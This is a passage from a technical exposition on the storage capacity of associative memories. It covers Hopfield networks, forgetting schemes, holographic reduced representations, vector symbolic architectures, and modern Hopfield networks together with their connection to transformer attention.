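| Any set of patterns whatever, exactly right | Best possible | at most $d$ | 1,000 |
| Random patterns, exactly right | Best possible | $2d$ | 2,000 |

The first two formulas describe very large networks and give rather low capacity limits at this size. With 72 patterns, the estimated error rate is one wrong unit for every ten patterns, so about nine in ten should have no errors.

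The network's 138 patterns are far fewer than the 13,200 pairs that a Hebbian matrix of the same size holds under top-1 retrieval, because the network has to produce all 1,000 values of a pattern, while top-1 retrieval only has to pick an item from a list stored outside the matrix. But measured in bits, the same rule stores roughly the same amount of information in both cases. The network returns 138 patterns of 1,000 bits, or about 0.14 bits for each of the million entries in its matrix (slightly less after allowing for errors). Identifying one of 13,200 values takes 13.7 bits, so the 13,200 pairs come to 0.18 bits per entry.

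This capacity is small for images. In *Memory in Plain Sight*, Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues (2023) use the example of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. Each image has 784 pixels, so a Hopfield network with one unit per pixel could hold about 110 of them. Even that figure assumes random patterns, and handwritten digits are far too similar to count as random.

### What happens above the limit

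Retrieval errors remain rare up to a load of about $0.138d$. For 1,000 units, the equations of Amit and colleagues give about one wrong unit per pattern with 100 patterns stored, three with 120, six with 130 and 15 with 138. Beyond that, the equations have no solution near a stored pattern, and the overlap drops abruptly from 0.967 rather than declining gradually towards zero.

The simple crosstalk estimate does not predict this, since $\Phi(-\sqrt{d/n})$ rises smoothly and is still only 0.4% at the limit. Dehghani explains that the estimate leaves out feedback between errors, because it puts the network exactly in the stored pattern and checks each unit once. When a few units flip, they flip in the direction the other patterns push them. This increases the state's overlaps with those patterns, which increases the crosstalk for all the remaining units. Below the limit, this feedback adds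 a few more errors and then dies out. At the limit, it has increased the variance of the crosstalk by about half, and at any higher load it carries the state far from the stored pattern.

When a Hopfield network is loaded beyond its capacity, all the patterns fail together, whereas a full filing cabinet can't take another file but keeps the ones it has. The Hebbian sum doesn't depend on the order in which patterns are added, so the last pattern is stored no differently from the first, and each is subject to crosstalk from all the others. Hopfield already reported that going beyond capacity "makes all memory states irretrievable".

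In small networks the capacity limit is not sharp. When Hopfield stored 15 patterns in 100 units, he found that about half of them led to stable states with fewer than five errors, while the others drifted to something quite different. Whether a pattern stays close to its stored form depends on its chance overlaps with the others.

Above the limit, the network still has plenty of stable states, but they no longer identify particular patterns. Such states also exist well below the limit. Amit and colleagues found that, with between $0.051d$ and $0.138d$ stored patterns, states unrelated to any pattern have lower energy than the ones near the patterns. Retrieval still works in this range because a network that starts close to a pattern would have to cross an energy barrier proportional to $d$ to get away, and its updates never increase the energy.

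The collapse also separates retrieval from storage in an unexpected direction. Suppose we store 200 random patterns in 1,000 units, so that none of them can be retrieved. If we then subtract the outer products of any 100, the weights are exactly those of a network that never held them, and the other 100 come back with about one wrong unit each. Their contributions were in the weights all along, unchanged. The overload had made them irretrievable without erasing them. (As with the small grid, this works only for patterns that we already know.)

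### Memories that forget gradually

To avoid the collapse, a network has to lose old patterns as it gains new ones. Hopfield suggested limiting the weights to whole numbers from −3 to 3 (before any division by $d$). A weight at 3 stays there when a new pattern would increase it, but a decrease still lowers it to 2. In a network of 100 units, this keeps recent patterns retrievable, with slightly more noise, while the oldest ones stop being stable. Giorgio Parisi analyzed memories with bounded weights in 1986. That year, Jean-Pierre Nadal and colleagues called such memories palimpsests, after the parchments that medieval scribes scraped clean and reused. They also considered a scheme without bounds, in which each new pattern changes the weights more than the one before.

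Since only the relative strengths matter, that scheme is equivalent to shrinking all the old weights by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ whenever a new pattern arrives. This version allows a quick estimate of the cost. A pattern that is $k$ steps old has a strength of about $e^{-\varepsilon k}$. The squares of all the strengths add up to $1/(2\varepsilon)$, so the crosstalk is what $1/(2\varepsilon)$ patterns at full strength would cause. If we apply the usual limit to the crosstalk relative to the pattern's own strength, the pattern remains retrievable as long as

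$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon k}}{2\varepsilon} < 0.138d$$

The best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives $k = 0.138d/e$, or about $0.05d$. With 1,000 units, the weights should shrink by about 1% at each step, and the network holds roughly the 50 latest patterns, no matter how many came before. The Hebbian sum holds 138 patterns, but only if we store no more than that.

In this scheme, a forgotten pattern is still present in the weights as a faint contribution of known size, and someone who knew the pattern and its age could subtract it. Bounded weights don't allow that. If a weight is already at its limit of 3, a new pattern that would increase it leaves it unchanged, and subtracting the pattern later lowers the weight to 2 instead of restoring it to 3. A pattern's effect on the weights depends on what the network had stored before, so nobody can undo it exactly without a record of which increases were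 blocked.

### Stable states and usable memories

A network that starts in a stable pattern stays there, but a memory is useful only if the network can also recover it from an incomplete or faulty cue. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the network ends up at that attractor. In the four-unit network above, both patterns were stable, but neither had a reliable basin, because a single wrong unit left the outcome to chance.

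The pseudo-inverse rule at full load is an extreme case. Storing $d$ patterns as their own values makes its matrix the identity, which returns every input unchanged. Every state is therefore stable, including the $d$ stored patterns, and the network corrects no errors.

With Hebbian weights and a moderate load, basins of attraction are large. If a fraction $f$ of the units in the cue is wrong, the signal at each unit drops from 1 to $1 - 2f$, while the crosstalk stays about the same size. With 72 patterns stored in 1,000 units and 100 wrong units in the cue, the signal is 0.8 and the typical crosstalk is 0.27. Updating every unit once in response to the original cue leaves only one or two units wrong. If the cue has 300 wrong units, the same update leaves about 70 wrong.

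After the first round, the errors are no longer independent of the patterns, so the same estimate is not valid for later rounds. Komlós and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, gave a proof that handles these rounds. They showed that below $d/(4\log d)$ patterns, every pattern's basin includes all cues with up to a certain fraction of wrong units, even if an adversary picks which ones. Earlier proofs had covered cues with randomly placed errors.

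Hopfield measured basins in a small network with five patterns and 30 units. The network reached the pattern nearest the cue more than 90% of the time when they differed in up to five units, but only 20% of the time when they differed in twelve. When he started the network from random states, about 85% of runs ended at a stored pattern or its negative, and 10% at stable states with no obvious meaning. Some stored states attracted 20 times as many runs as others, although Hopfield had stored them all in the same way. The size of a pattern's basin therefore depends on the whole set of stored patterns, not only on the pattern's own outer product.

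Gardner's calculation shows what a basin costs when the weights are as good as possible. At $2d$ patterns, some units receive an input that only just has the right sign, and the slightest error in the cue can tip them over. She therefore also required a margin. The input must favour the right value by at least $\kappa$ times the length of the unit's list of weights. The largest number of random patterns is then

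$$n = \frac{d}{(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa) + \kappa\,\phi(\kappa)}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. With $\kappa = 0$ the denominator is ½, which gives $2d$ again. With $\kappa = 2$ it is almost exactly 5, so a network of 1,000 units can hold only 200 patterns instead of 2,000. In return, a cue with 100 randomly placed errors will have about four left, at most, after one round of updates.

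## Holographic representations: many bound pairs in one vector

In linear associators and Hopfield networks, an item is a vector with $d$ entries, but the memory is a matrix with $d^2$ entries, so one memory can't serve as an item in another. This is a problem for representing sentences like "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", where one of the associated items (Mark eating the fish) is itself a set of associations.

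In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which keep the full outer product of the vectors they combine. For a key and a value, this is the matrix of the linear associator. Combining three vectors takes $d^3$ numbers, and each additional vector multiplies the size by $d$. With $d = 1000$, a pair takes a million numbers and a triple takes a billion. Plate's *Holographic Reduced Representations* (1995) avoided this growth by compressing each outer product into a vector with $d$ entries.

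### Two pairs in four numbers

Plate's scheme binds a key to a value by circular convolution. If we write $k[i]$ for entry $i$ of the key, number the entries from 0 and let the numbering wrap around at the end, the result is

$$t[j] = \sum_i k[i]\,v[j-i]$$

Each entry of $t$ is the sum of one diagonal of the outer product, where a diagonal that runs off one edge continues at the opposite edge. To store several pairs, we add their convolutions to get a single vector called the trace.

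The circular convolution of the key $k_1 = (1, 1, 1, -1)$ with the value $v_1 = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ is $(-2, 2, 2, -2)$, where the first entry is $1 - 1 - 1 - 1 = -2$. A second pair, $k_2 = (-1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $v_2 = (1, -1, 1, 1)$, gives $(0, 4, 0, 0)$. The trace that stores both pairs is the sum of the two convolutions, $(-2, 6, 2, -2)$.

Unbinding a value uses a related operation, circular correlation:

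$$\hat{v}[j] = \frac{1}{k \cdot k}\sum_i k[i]\,t[i+j]$$

| Key | Signal | Crosstalk | Output | Match with $v_1$, $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, 1) | (2, 2, −2, 0) | **6**, −2 |
| $k_2$ | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (2, −2, 0, 2) | −2, **6** |

Neither output is exact, but a clean-up memory that contains $v_1$ and $v_2$ picks the right one each time.

The two keys are orthogonal, so a matrix would have returned both values without error. In the trace, the crosstalk has the same length as the signal, because overlaps between shifted copies of the keys also affect convolution. Here $k_2$ is $k_1$ moved one place to the right, so looking up $k_1$ also returns $v_2$ at full strength, moved one place to the right. With long random vectors, each additional pair also contributes crosstalk about as long as the signal, but in a random direction, so its dot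 product with any one candidate is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the signal's.

### Why correlation undoes convolution

This is easier to see with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a vector as a set of frequencies, each with a magnitude and an angle. At each frequency, convolution multiplies the magnitudes of the key and the value and adds their angles. Correlating the result with the key multiplies by the key's magnitude again but subtracts its angle. The key's angle cancels, leaving the value's component multiplied by the square of the key's magnitude.

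For a random key, these squares average 1 but vary a lot across frequencies, so even a trace of a single pair returns the value with noise about as large as the value. Dividing by the key's magnitude instead of multiplying by it would recover a lone value exactly, but it would magnify the crosstalk from other pairs wherever the key's magnitude is small, so Plate usually prefers correlation.

The two methods coincide if the key has magnitude 1 at every frequency. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues note in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) that it can be practical to use only such vectors. Both keys in the example have this property after rescaling. The key (1, 1, 1, 1) is the opposite extreme, with all its strength at one frequency. It is a good key for a matrix, but convolution with it keeps only the sum of a value's entries.

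### Cleaning up the result

The trace returns only noisy vectors, so Plate's system needs a clean-up memory that contains every item it might have to produce. He thought Hopfield networks were probably unsuitable for this because they hold too few vectors for their size. In his simulations, he kept the vectors in an array and compared the output with each of them. The holographic trace thus depends on a slot memory, which is usually much larger than the trace.

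In one of Plate's examples, which uses 512-dimensional vectors, the vector for "Mark ate the fish" is the sum of a label for eating, the agent role bound to Mark and the object role bound to the fish. Unbinding the agent role gives a vector whose dot product is 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. John and Paul score so high because Plate built each person's vector partly from shared vectors for "being" and "person". He calculated that the probability of identifying Mark correctly would be at least 0.996 with three other people on the system's list and about 0.984 with a hundred others.

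For "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", he bound the whole vector of the first sentence to another object role. Unbinding both roles in succession to find who ate gives a much narrower margin, with 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul. It is safer to extract the inner sentence first, clean it up and then unbind its agent, but this works only because the list of candidates includes "Mark ate the fish" as an item.

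### How many items a trace can hold

Frady and colleagues calculated how accurately such a memory can be read. In their main example, the items are letters in a sequence, each bound to its position, and the trace is their sum. To read a letter, we unbind its position and compare the output with all $m$ symbols of the alphabet. The right symbol scores about 1 and the wrong ones about 0. With $n$ letters in the trace, each score has bell-curve noise of about $\sqrt{n/d}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

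$$s = \sqrt{d/n}$$

The probability of reading a letter correctly is

$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(h)\,\left[\Phi(h+s)\right]^{m-1}\,dh$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are again the height of the standard bell curve and the area to the left of a point under it. The variable $h$ is the noise in the right symbol's score. The bracket is the chance that one given wrong symbol scores lower, the exponent extends this to all $m-1$ of them, and the integral averages over $h$.

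The table applies the formula to 10,000 dimensions and 27 symbols (the alphabet and a space). The last column gives the information in the answers, after allowing for errors.

| Letters in the trace | $s$ | Read correctly | Bits per entry of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.3 | 99.99% | 0.12 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 98.6% | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 85% | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 59% | 0.37 |
| 4,000 | 1.6 | 36% | 0.33 |

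Accuracy falls quickly after 500 letters, but it doesn't collapse suddenly as it does in a Hopfield network, because each letter is read in one step and errors can't compound. Even with 4,000 letters, the memory does far better than guessing, which would be right 4% of the time.

Frady and colleagues found that the formula matched their simulations of several schemes, including Plate's. They also trained the encoding and decoding vectors in a network of 1,000 units, but accuracy never exceeded the formula's prediction for random vectors. Training a matrix can quadruple the number of pairs it holds, but that training fits the matrix to a particular set of pairs, whereas this network had to handle any sequence it was given.

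For a Hebbian matrix, the corresponding signal-to-noise ratio is $\sqrt{d^2/n}$. In both cases, the ratio is the square root of the number of memory entries per stored item. With $d = 1000$ and a list of 20,000 values, a matrix holds 20,000 pairs with an error rate below 1%, and a trace can therefore hold about 20. Compressing the outer product from $d^2$ numbers to $d$ reduces capacity by a factor of $d$, so the information stored per number is about the same.

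### Half a bit per entry

The information recovered from the trace peaks at nearly 0.4 bits per entry for 27 symbols, at a load where about a third of the retrieved symbols are wrong. With much longer lists of symbols, Frady and colleagues find more than 0.5 bits. Plate's earlier approximation gave only about 0.11 bits for the 27-symbol case, because it is accurate only where errors are rare.

Half a bit is a small part of what each entry of the trace contains. If the vectors consist of +1s and −1s, each entry of a trace with 500 letters is a sum of 500 signs, which takes about 5.5 bits to write down. Only 0.23 of those 5.5 bits can be recovered as information about the letters.

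Better decoding methods recover more information. Kleyko and colleagues report capacities of 1.2 and later 1.4 bits per entry, using methods that do more than compare each output with the list once. Plate had suggested a simple method of this kind for sequences, in which the decoder subtracts each item from the trace after identifying it, so that the item no longer interferes with the rest. However, subtracting a wrongly identified item adds crosstalk.

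### A comparison of eleven schemes

Plate's scheme is one of many for binding and adding vectors, called vector symbolic architectures. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, tested eleven of them. For each, they drew 1,000 random vectors, added between 2 and 50 of these, and checked whether the vectors most similar to the sum were the ones they had added. They then repeated the test with bound pairs and recorded how many dimensions each scheme needed for 99% accuracy. The table shows how many dimensions five of the schemes needed for 15 items.

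| Scheme | 15 vectors | 15 bound pairs |
|---|---|---|
| +1s and −1s, full sums kept | 470 | 490 |
| Plate's circular convolution | 510 | 520 |
| +1s and −1s, only the sign of each sum kept | 790 | 780 |
| Complex numbers, only the angles kept | 330 | 340 |
| Mostly zeros, bound by shifting the whole vector | 320 | 570 |

Binding adds very little to the number of dimensions required in the first four schemes, so the limit comes from adding the bound pairs together. Keeping only the signs of the sum raises the requirement much more. If it lowers the ratio of signal to crosstalk by the same factor as in Hopfield's network, $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the number of dimensions required should rise from 470 to about 740, which is close to what Schlegel and colleagues found.

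The complex scheme does best partly because each entry counts as one dimension but contributes two coordinates to a comparison, the cosine and sine of its angle. When Frady and colleagues count each complex entry as two numbers, the scheme follows the same formula as the others.

In a separate test, Schlegel and colleagues bound a 1,024-dimensional vector to as many as 40 random vectors, one after another, and then unbound them in reverse order. With Plate's scheme, the result grew less similar to the original as more vectors were bound. A scheme with an exact inverse would have returned the original unchanged. Deeply nested structures therefore need either a scheme with an exact inverse or a clean-up along the way.

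### Long lists of candidates

The length of the list matters far less than the number of items in the trace. A given wrong candidate beats the right one with a probability of at most $\frac{1}{2}e^{-s^2/4}$, and there are $m-1$ wrong candidates. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate we are willing to accept, it is therefore enough to have

$$d = 4n\left[\log(m-1) - \log(2\varepsilon)\right]$$

The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the number of items, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 100 items, 10,000 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the list of candidates can contain about 1.4 billion entries. Doubling the dimensions to 20,000 allows either 200 items with the same list or 100 items with a list of about $10^{20}$ candidates.

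This is less remarkable when measured in bits, because squaring the length of the list only doubles the information in each item. Schlegel and colleagues confirmed the pattern by adding ten vectors together and lengthening the list. For every scheme, the list could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions without loss of accuracy.

Written out in full, the list of 1.4 billion candidates with 10,000 entries each contains 14 trillion numbers, compared with 10,000 in the trace. Kleyko and colleagues point out that a system doesn't always have to store such a list explicitly, because it can recreate the vectors when it needs them, for instance with a random number generator that has a fixed starting point and so produces the same vectors every time. Even then, the information about which vectors are candidates comes from outside the trace.

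### Is it there, or which one is it?

Checking whether a particular vector is in a sum is easier than finding out which vectors are in it. We take the vector's dot product with the sum and answer yes if the result is above one half. With 500 vectors in the sum and 10,000 dimensions, the noise is about 0.22 and the answer is wrong about 1.3% of the time, however many other vectors exist. We don't need a list of candidates, but we must already have the vector we are checking.

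To find which of a million vectors are present, we would have to ask this about each one. At the same load, we would get about 12,700 false alarms along with the 500 vectors that are present. With only 100 vectors in the sum, the noise drops to 0.1, and the expected number of false alarms is less than one. Plate gives a smaller example, with 3 out of 100 possible vectors added together in 64 dimensions. Even with the best cut-off, 0.65, the complete answer is right only 68% of the time. The cut-off is above one half because there are 97 chances of a false alarm and only three of a miss.

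The Bloom filter, a data structure that Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, handles only questions of the first kind. It is a row of bits, all initially off, and adding an item switches on a few bits determined by that item. To look up an item, we check whether all its bits are on. Items that were added always pass, and any other item passes only if the stored items happen to have switched on all its bits. About ten bits per item keep false alarms to 1%, however long the items are. Kleyko and colleagues classify the Bloom filter as a vector symbolic architecture in which "or" takes the place of addition.

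We can't remove a known item from a Bloom filter, as we can from a sum, because another item may depend on the same bits.

Choosing the nearest candidate from a list can also produce an answer where there is none. Plate asked for the object of "John ate", a sentence that has no object. The best match was "food", which he attributed to coincidence. Its score was only 0.07, so a minimum score would have ruled it out. Frady and colleagues also analyze decoding with a minimum score. They show that when every position is filled, it can never be more accurate than choosing the highest score, because a correct answer may fall below the minimum.

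The candidate list also determines what counts as noise. Kleyko and colleagues note that if a crosstalk vector were on the list, the system would not treat it as noise. For example, looking up $k_1$ in the four-number trace (−2, 6, 2, −2) gives (2, 2, −2, 0), which matches both $v_1$ and (1, 1, −1, 1) with a score of 6. If the list contained (1, 1, −1, 1) instead of $v_1$, the clean-up memory would return that vector.

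The trace does not rule out this answer. As with the small matrix, other pairs would have produced the same numbers, here $k_1$ bound to (1, 1, −1, 1) and $k_2$ bound to (1, −1, −1, 1). With long random vectors and a fixed list, such a coincidence is extremely unlikely. Without a list, alternatives always exist, because $n$ values have $nd$ entries in total and the trace has only $d$ numbers. If the keys have equal magnitude at every frequency, we could choose all but one of the values freely and still find a last value that produces exactly the same trace.

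## Modern Hopfield networks and attention: one slot per item

A Hopfield network of 1,000 units holds about 138 random patterns with Hebbian weights and would hold 2,000 with the best possible weights. Modern Hopfield networks, also called dense associative memories, can have many more stable patterns than units, and in some versions the number grows exponentially with the number of units. They use a different energy function, and most also store their patterns in a different place.

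### A steeper energy function

Hopfield's energy adds up the squares of the state's overlaps with the stored patterns. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a higher power $a$. If $x^p$ is pattern $p$ and $s$ is the current state, the energy is

$$E = -\sum_p (x^p \cdot s)^a$$

To update a unit, the network compares the energies of the two states in which that unit is +1 or −1 and picks the lower one. In a large network this amounts to

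$$s_i \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_p x_i^p\,(x^p \cdot s)^{a-1}\Big)$$

Each pattern pushes the unit towards its own value, with a strength equal to its overlap raised to the power $a-1$.

Suppose a network of 1,000 units is in one of its stored patterns. The dot product with that pattern is 1,000, and the dot product with an unrelated one is typically about 32, the square root of 1,000. When $a = 2$, as in Hopfield's network, an unrelated pattern therefore contributes 1/32 as much as the correct one. When $a = 3$, it contributes only 1/1,000 as much. The unrelated contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so it takes about a thousand of them to match the correct pattern's contribution when $a = 2$ and about a million when $a = 3$. In general, the capacity of a network of $d$ units is of order $d^{a-1}$.

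For exact recall, Krotov and Hopfield estimate it as

$$n = \frac{d^{a-1}}{2\,(2a-3)!!\,\log d}$$

where $(2a-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $2a-3$. This factor is 1, 3 and 15 for the first three powers. It grows because a high power magnifies the occasional large overlap much more than the typical one.

| Power $a$ | Strength of a typical unrelated pattern | Exact recall, $d = 1000$ | 0.5% of units unstable, $d = 1000$ |
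|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/32 | 72 | 150 |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 24,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 1/32,000 | 4.8 million | 10 million |

The last column depends on the 0.5% threshold, which Krotov and Hopfield call arbitrary. It is also based only on whether each unit would keep its value in the stored pattern, and leaves out the feedback between errors that makes the original network collapse. The formula for exact recall is better supported, since Demircigil and co-authors later proved it for a closely related network.

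Krotov and Hopfield also give an example with three units and four patterns: (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). The third unit is +1 exactly when the first two differ. Under Hebbian storage the four contributions cancel, so every weight between two units is zero. The sum of the squared dot products is 12 for all eight possible states, so the energy doesn't distinguish the stored patterns from the others. With $a = 3$, the energy is −24 for the four stored patterns and +24 for the other four states, so all four patterns are stable.

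### Exponentially many patterns

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, replaced the power with an exponential, so that each pattern contributes $e^{x^p \cdot s}$ to the sum. They proved that a large network of $d$ units can then store almost $2^{d/2}$ random patterns. For 100 units, that is about $10^{15}$.

Their theorem also covers faulty cues. If a fraction $f$ of the units in the cue is wrong, one round of updates still corrects all of them with high probability, as long as the number of patterns stays below

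$$e^{d\,I(1-2f)/2}, \qquad I(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+x)\log(1+x) + (1-x)\log(1-x)\big]$$

This is a statement about very large networks, but putting $d = 100$ into it gives an idea of the price of error correction.

| Wrong units in the cue | Limit on the number of patterns | For $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | $2^{0.50d}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| 1% | $2^{0.46d}$ | $7 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 10% | $2^{0.27d}$ | $10^{8}$ |
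| 25% | $2^{0.09d}$ | 690 |

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, summarize this result as a capacity of $2^{d/2}$ at which the radius of attraction vanishes. The radius does vanish at that limit, but a network storing $2^{\alpha d}$ patterns, for any fixed positive $\alpha$ below one half, still has exponential capacity and corrects a fixed percentage of wrong units.

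The limit comes from the chance that a random pattern is as close to the cue as the right pattern, which is about $e^{-d\,I(1-2f)}$. With $n$ cues and $n$ patterns, there are about $n^2$ ways for this to happen, and their total probability is negligible when $n$ is below the theorem's limit. The exponential network therefore does as well as searching the complete list of patterns for the one nearest the cue, which is the best possible method when errors are placed at random.

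### From the update rule to attention

Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential network from units that are +1 or −1 to vectors of arbitrary real numbers. Put the $n$ stored patterns into a matrix $X$, one per row. Their update rule is

$$s \leftarrow X^T\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X s)$$

The product $Xs$ contains the dot product of the state with each pattern. After these numbers are multiplied by $\beta$, the softmax function raises $e$ to each one and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by $X^T$ then averages the patterns with these weights. A large $\beta$ gives nearly all the weight to the best match, while a small one spreads it over many patterns. The corresponding energy is the logarithm of the exponential network's energy, with the sign adjusted, plus a term that stops the state from growing without bound.

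Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, use an operation called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Four changes turn the update rule into attention.

First, we update many states at once. With the states as the rows of a matrix $Q$ (the queries), the rule becomes $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Q X^T)X$, where softmax now acts on each row. Second, we compute the stored patterns and the states from other vectors. If the rows of $Y$ represent the positions to be searched and the rows of $R$ the positions that need information, then $X$ becomes $K = YW_K$, the keys, and $Q = RW_Q$. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_Q$ come from training. Third, we set $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys. Fourth, we multiply the result by another trained matrix $W_V$ and write $V = KW_V$ for the values. The outcome is

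$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

which is the formula for attention in transformers. In self-attention $R$ and $Y$ are the same text. Transformers also compute the values as $YW_V$, directly from the text instead of from the keys, so the vector that comes back need not resemble the one that matched.

The three pairs from the worked example show what softmax adds. The third key has a dot product of 4 with itself and 2 with each of the other two keys. In the Hebbian matrix, crosstalk canceled the first entry of the third value, (−1, 1, 1).

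| Method | Weights on $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$ | Output for $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian matrix | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| Attention, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | (−0.15, 0.58, 0.58) |
| Attention, $\beta = 2$ | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | (−0.93, 0.96, 0.96) |

The standard transformer setting for four-dimensional keys is $\beta = 0.5$, which is enough to restore the right signs. At $\beta = 2$ the output is close to an exact copy. The right key gets $e^{2\beta}$ times the weight of each other key, because its dot product is larger by 2. Ramsauer and colleagues call this difference in dot products the separation of a pattern, and they prove that the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows.

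### When a pattern counts as stored

Ramsauer and colleagues define a pattern as stored if a sphere around it contains a single fixed point of the update rule, all states in the sphere converge to that point, and the sphere doesn't intersect any other pattern's sphere. The fixed point can differ from the pattern, and the retrieval error is the distance between the pattern and what the network returns. The definition covers only the basins of attraction, not which numbers hold the pattern, so it is a strict version of being separately retrievable.

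Their capacity theorem applies to random patterns of length $L\sqrt{d-1}$. It allows a small probability $\delta$ of failure and guarantees that the number of patterns the network can store is at least

$$n = \sqrt{\delta}\;c^{(d-1)/4}$$

The base $c$ is $b/w$, where $b = 2\beta L^2/5$, $h = \frac{2}{d-1}\left(1 + \log(2\beta L^2\delta(d-1))\right)$, and $w$ is the solution of $we^w = be^h$. The theorem also requires $c$ to be large enough for the guarantee to cover at least two patterns.

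Ramsauer and colleagues calculate $c$ for two settings, both with $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, and get 3.15 for $d = 20$ and $L = 3$, and 1.37 for $d = 75$ and $L = 1$. The first two rows of the table give the results of putting these values into the formula for $n$, which they don't do themselves. The other two rows repeat the calculation for 200 dimensions.

| Dimension $d$ | Length of the patterns | Patterns guaranteed |
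|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.1 | 7 |
| 75 | 8.6 | 11 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 81,000 |
| 200 | 42.3 | $10^{23}$ |

Seven patterns in 20 dimensions and eleven in 75 are only lower bounds, but they are small compared with the 20 or 75 pairs that a linear associator can hold without error if the keys are orthogonal. Exponential growth soon dominates as the dimension increases. Patterns with larger norms also help, because their dot products are further apart when they enter the softmax.

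### Counting the numbers

The matrix $X$ has one row for each pattern, so $n$ patterns need $nd$ numbers. At 200 dimensions, the guaranteed 81,000 patterns need 16 million numbers, and the guaranteed $10^{23}$ patterns need $2 \times 10^{25}$. Exponential capacity therefore refers to how many rows the update rule can distinguish when each row has $d$ entries. It doesn't mean that exponentially many patterns fit into a fixed set of weights. *Mnemosyne* (2023) makes the same point about the exponential network, which has to store every memory explicitly and takes longer to compute as the number of memories grows.

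This makes the usual form of a modern Hopfield network a slot memory, which keeps each item in its own row and grows with the number of items. We can delete one row without changing the others. The softmax is a way of searching the rows.

If the patterns instead shared a fixed set of numbers, each of limited precision, the memory could store only a finite number of random patterns, whatever its energy function. $n$ random patterns of $d$ units contain $nd$ bits of information, which exceeds the memory's capacity when $n$ is large enough.

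For the power networks, a version with shared numbers does exist. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, write the energy for $a = 3$ in terms of a three-dimensional grid with $d^3$ entries,

$$T_{ijk} = \sum_p x_i^p x_j^p x_k^p$$

This is the Hebbian sum with triple products in place of pairs. Every pattern changes every entry, and the grid stays the same size however many patterns we add. In the example with three units, the grid has 27 entries. The six in which $i$, $j$ and $k$ are all different equal −4, and the rest are zero. Those six entries give all eight states the right energy, although none of them belongs to any one of the four patterns.

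The drawback is the size of the grid, which has a billion entries for 1,000 units. About 167 million of these are distinct, since the order of the three indices doesn't matter. At a capacity of 50,000 patterns, the grid stores 0.3 bits per distinct entry. Hopfield's original matrix, with 150 patterns and about half a million distinct weights, also stores 0.3 bits per weight. The steeper energy therefore raises the number of patterns by adding weights, without storing more in each one. A plain list of the 50,000 patterns would take 50 million bits, less than the grid does.

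The list and the grid define the same energy, so a network built either way returns the same patterns from the same cues. Retrieval tests therefore can't distinguish a network with one slot per pattern from a network with no such slots.

If no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, someone who had the cubic grid but no list of the patterns could in principle work out which ones went into it. This is because there is only one way to split the grid into as many triple products as there are patterns, a result that Richard Harshman published in 1970 and credited to Robert Jennrich. A matrix generally doesn't allow this, as the small worked example showed.

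### Squeezing the exponential network into a fixed vector

The exponential has no exact counterpart of a manageable size. Hoover, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features*, therefore approximated it. They used an energy based on the squared distance between the state and each pattern, and replaced each exponential with a dot product of two long vectors:

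$$\sum_p e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}|x^p - s|^2} \approx \sum_p \varphi(x^p)\cdot\varphi(s) = T\cdot\varphi(s), \qquad T = \sum_p \varphi(x^p)$$

Each entry of $\varphi(x)$ is the cosine or sine of a random weighted sum of the entries of $x$. After adding up the patterns' feature vectors to get $T$, we can discard the patterns. To store another pattern, we add its feature vector to $T$, and the number of entries in $T$ stays the same. The patterns are thus superposed in a single vector, much like in a holographic trace.

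Hoover and colleagues stored 20 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and retrieved them from cues in which the lower 40% was missing. The images contain 245,760 numbers and $T$ had 200,000, a saving of about 20%, which is far from exponential. This count excludes the random weights, which a program can recreate as needed. They expect more compression to be possible with a smaller $\beta$, more complete cues or a greater tolerance for error.

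In larger tests with 500 random binary patterns, the approximation's error in the energy near the stored patterns was about 100 times as large at $\beta = 50$ as at $\beta = 10$. When both $\beta$ and the number of dimensions were large, adding features stopped helping and the approximate network moved in almost random directions. However, cues at or close to a stored pattern could still retrieve it, even at high $\beta$, once the number of features passed a threshold.

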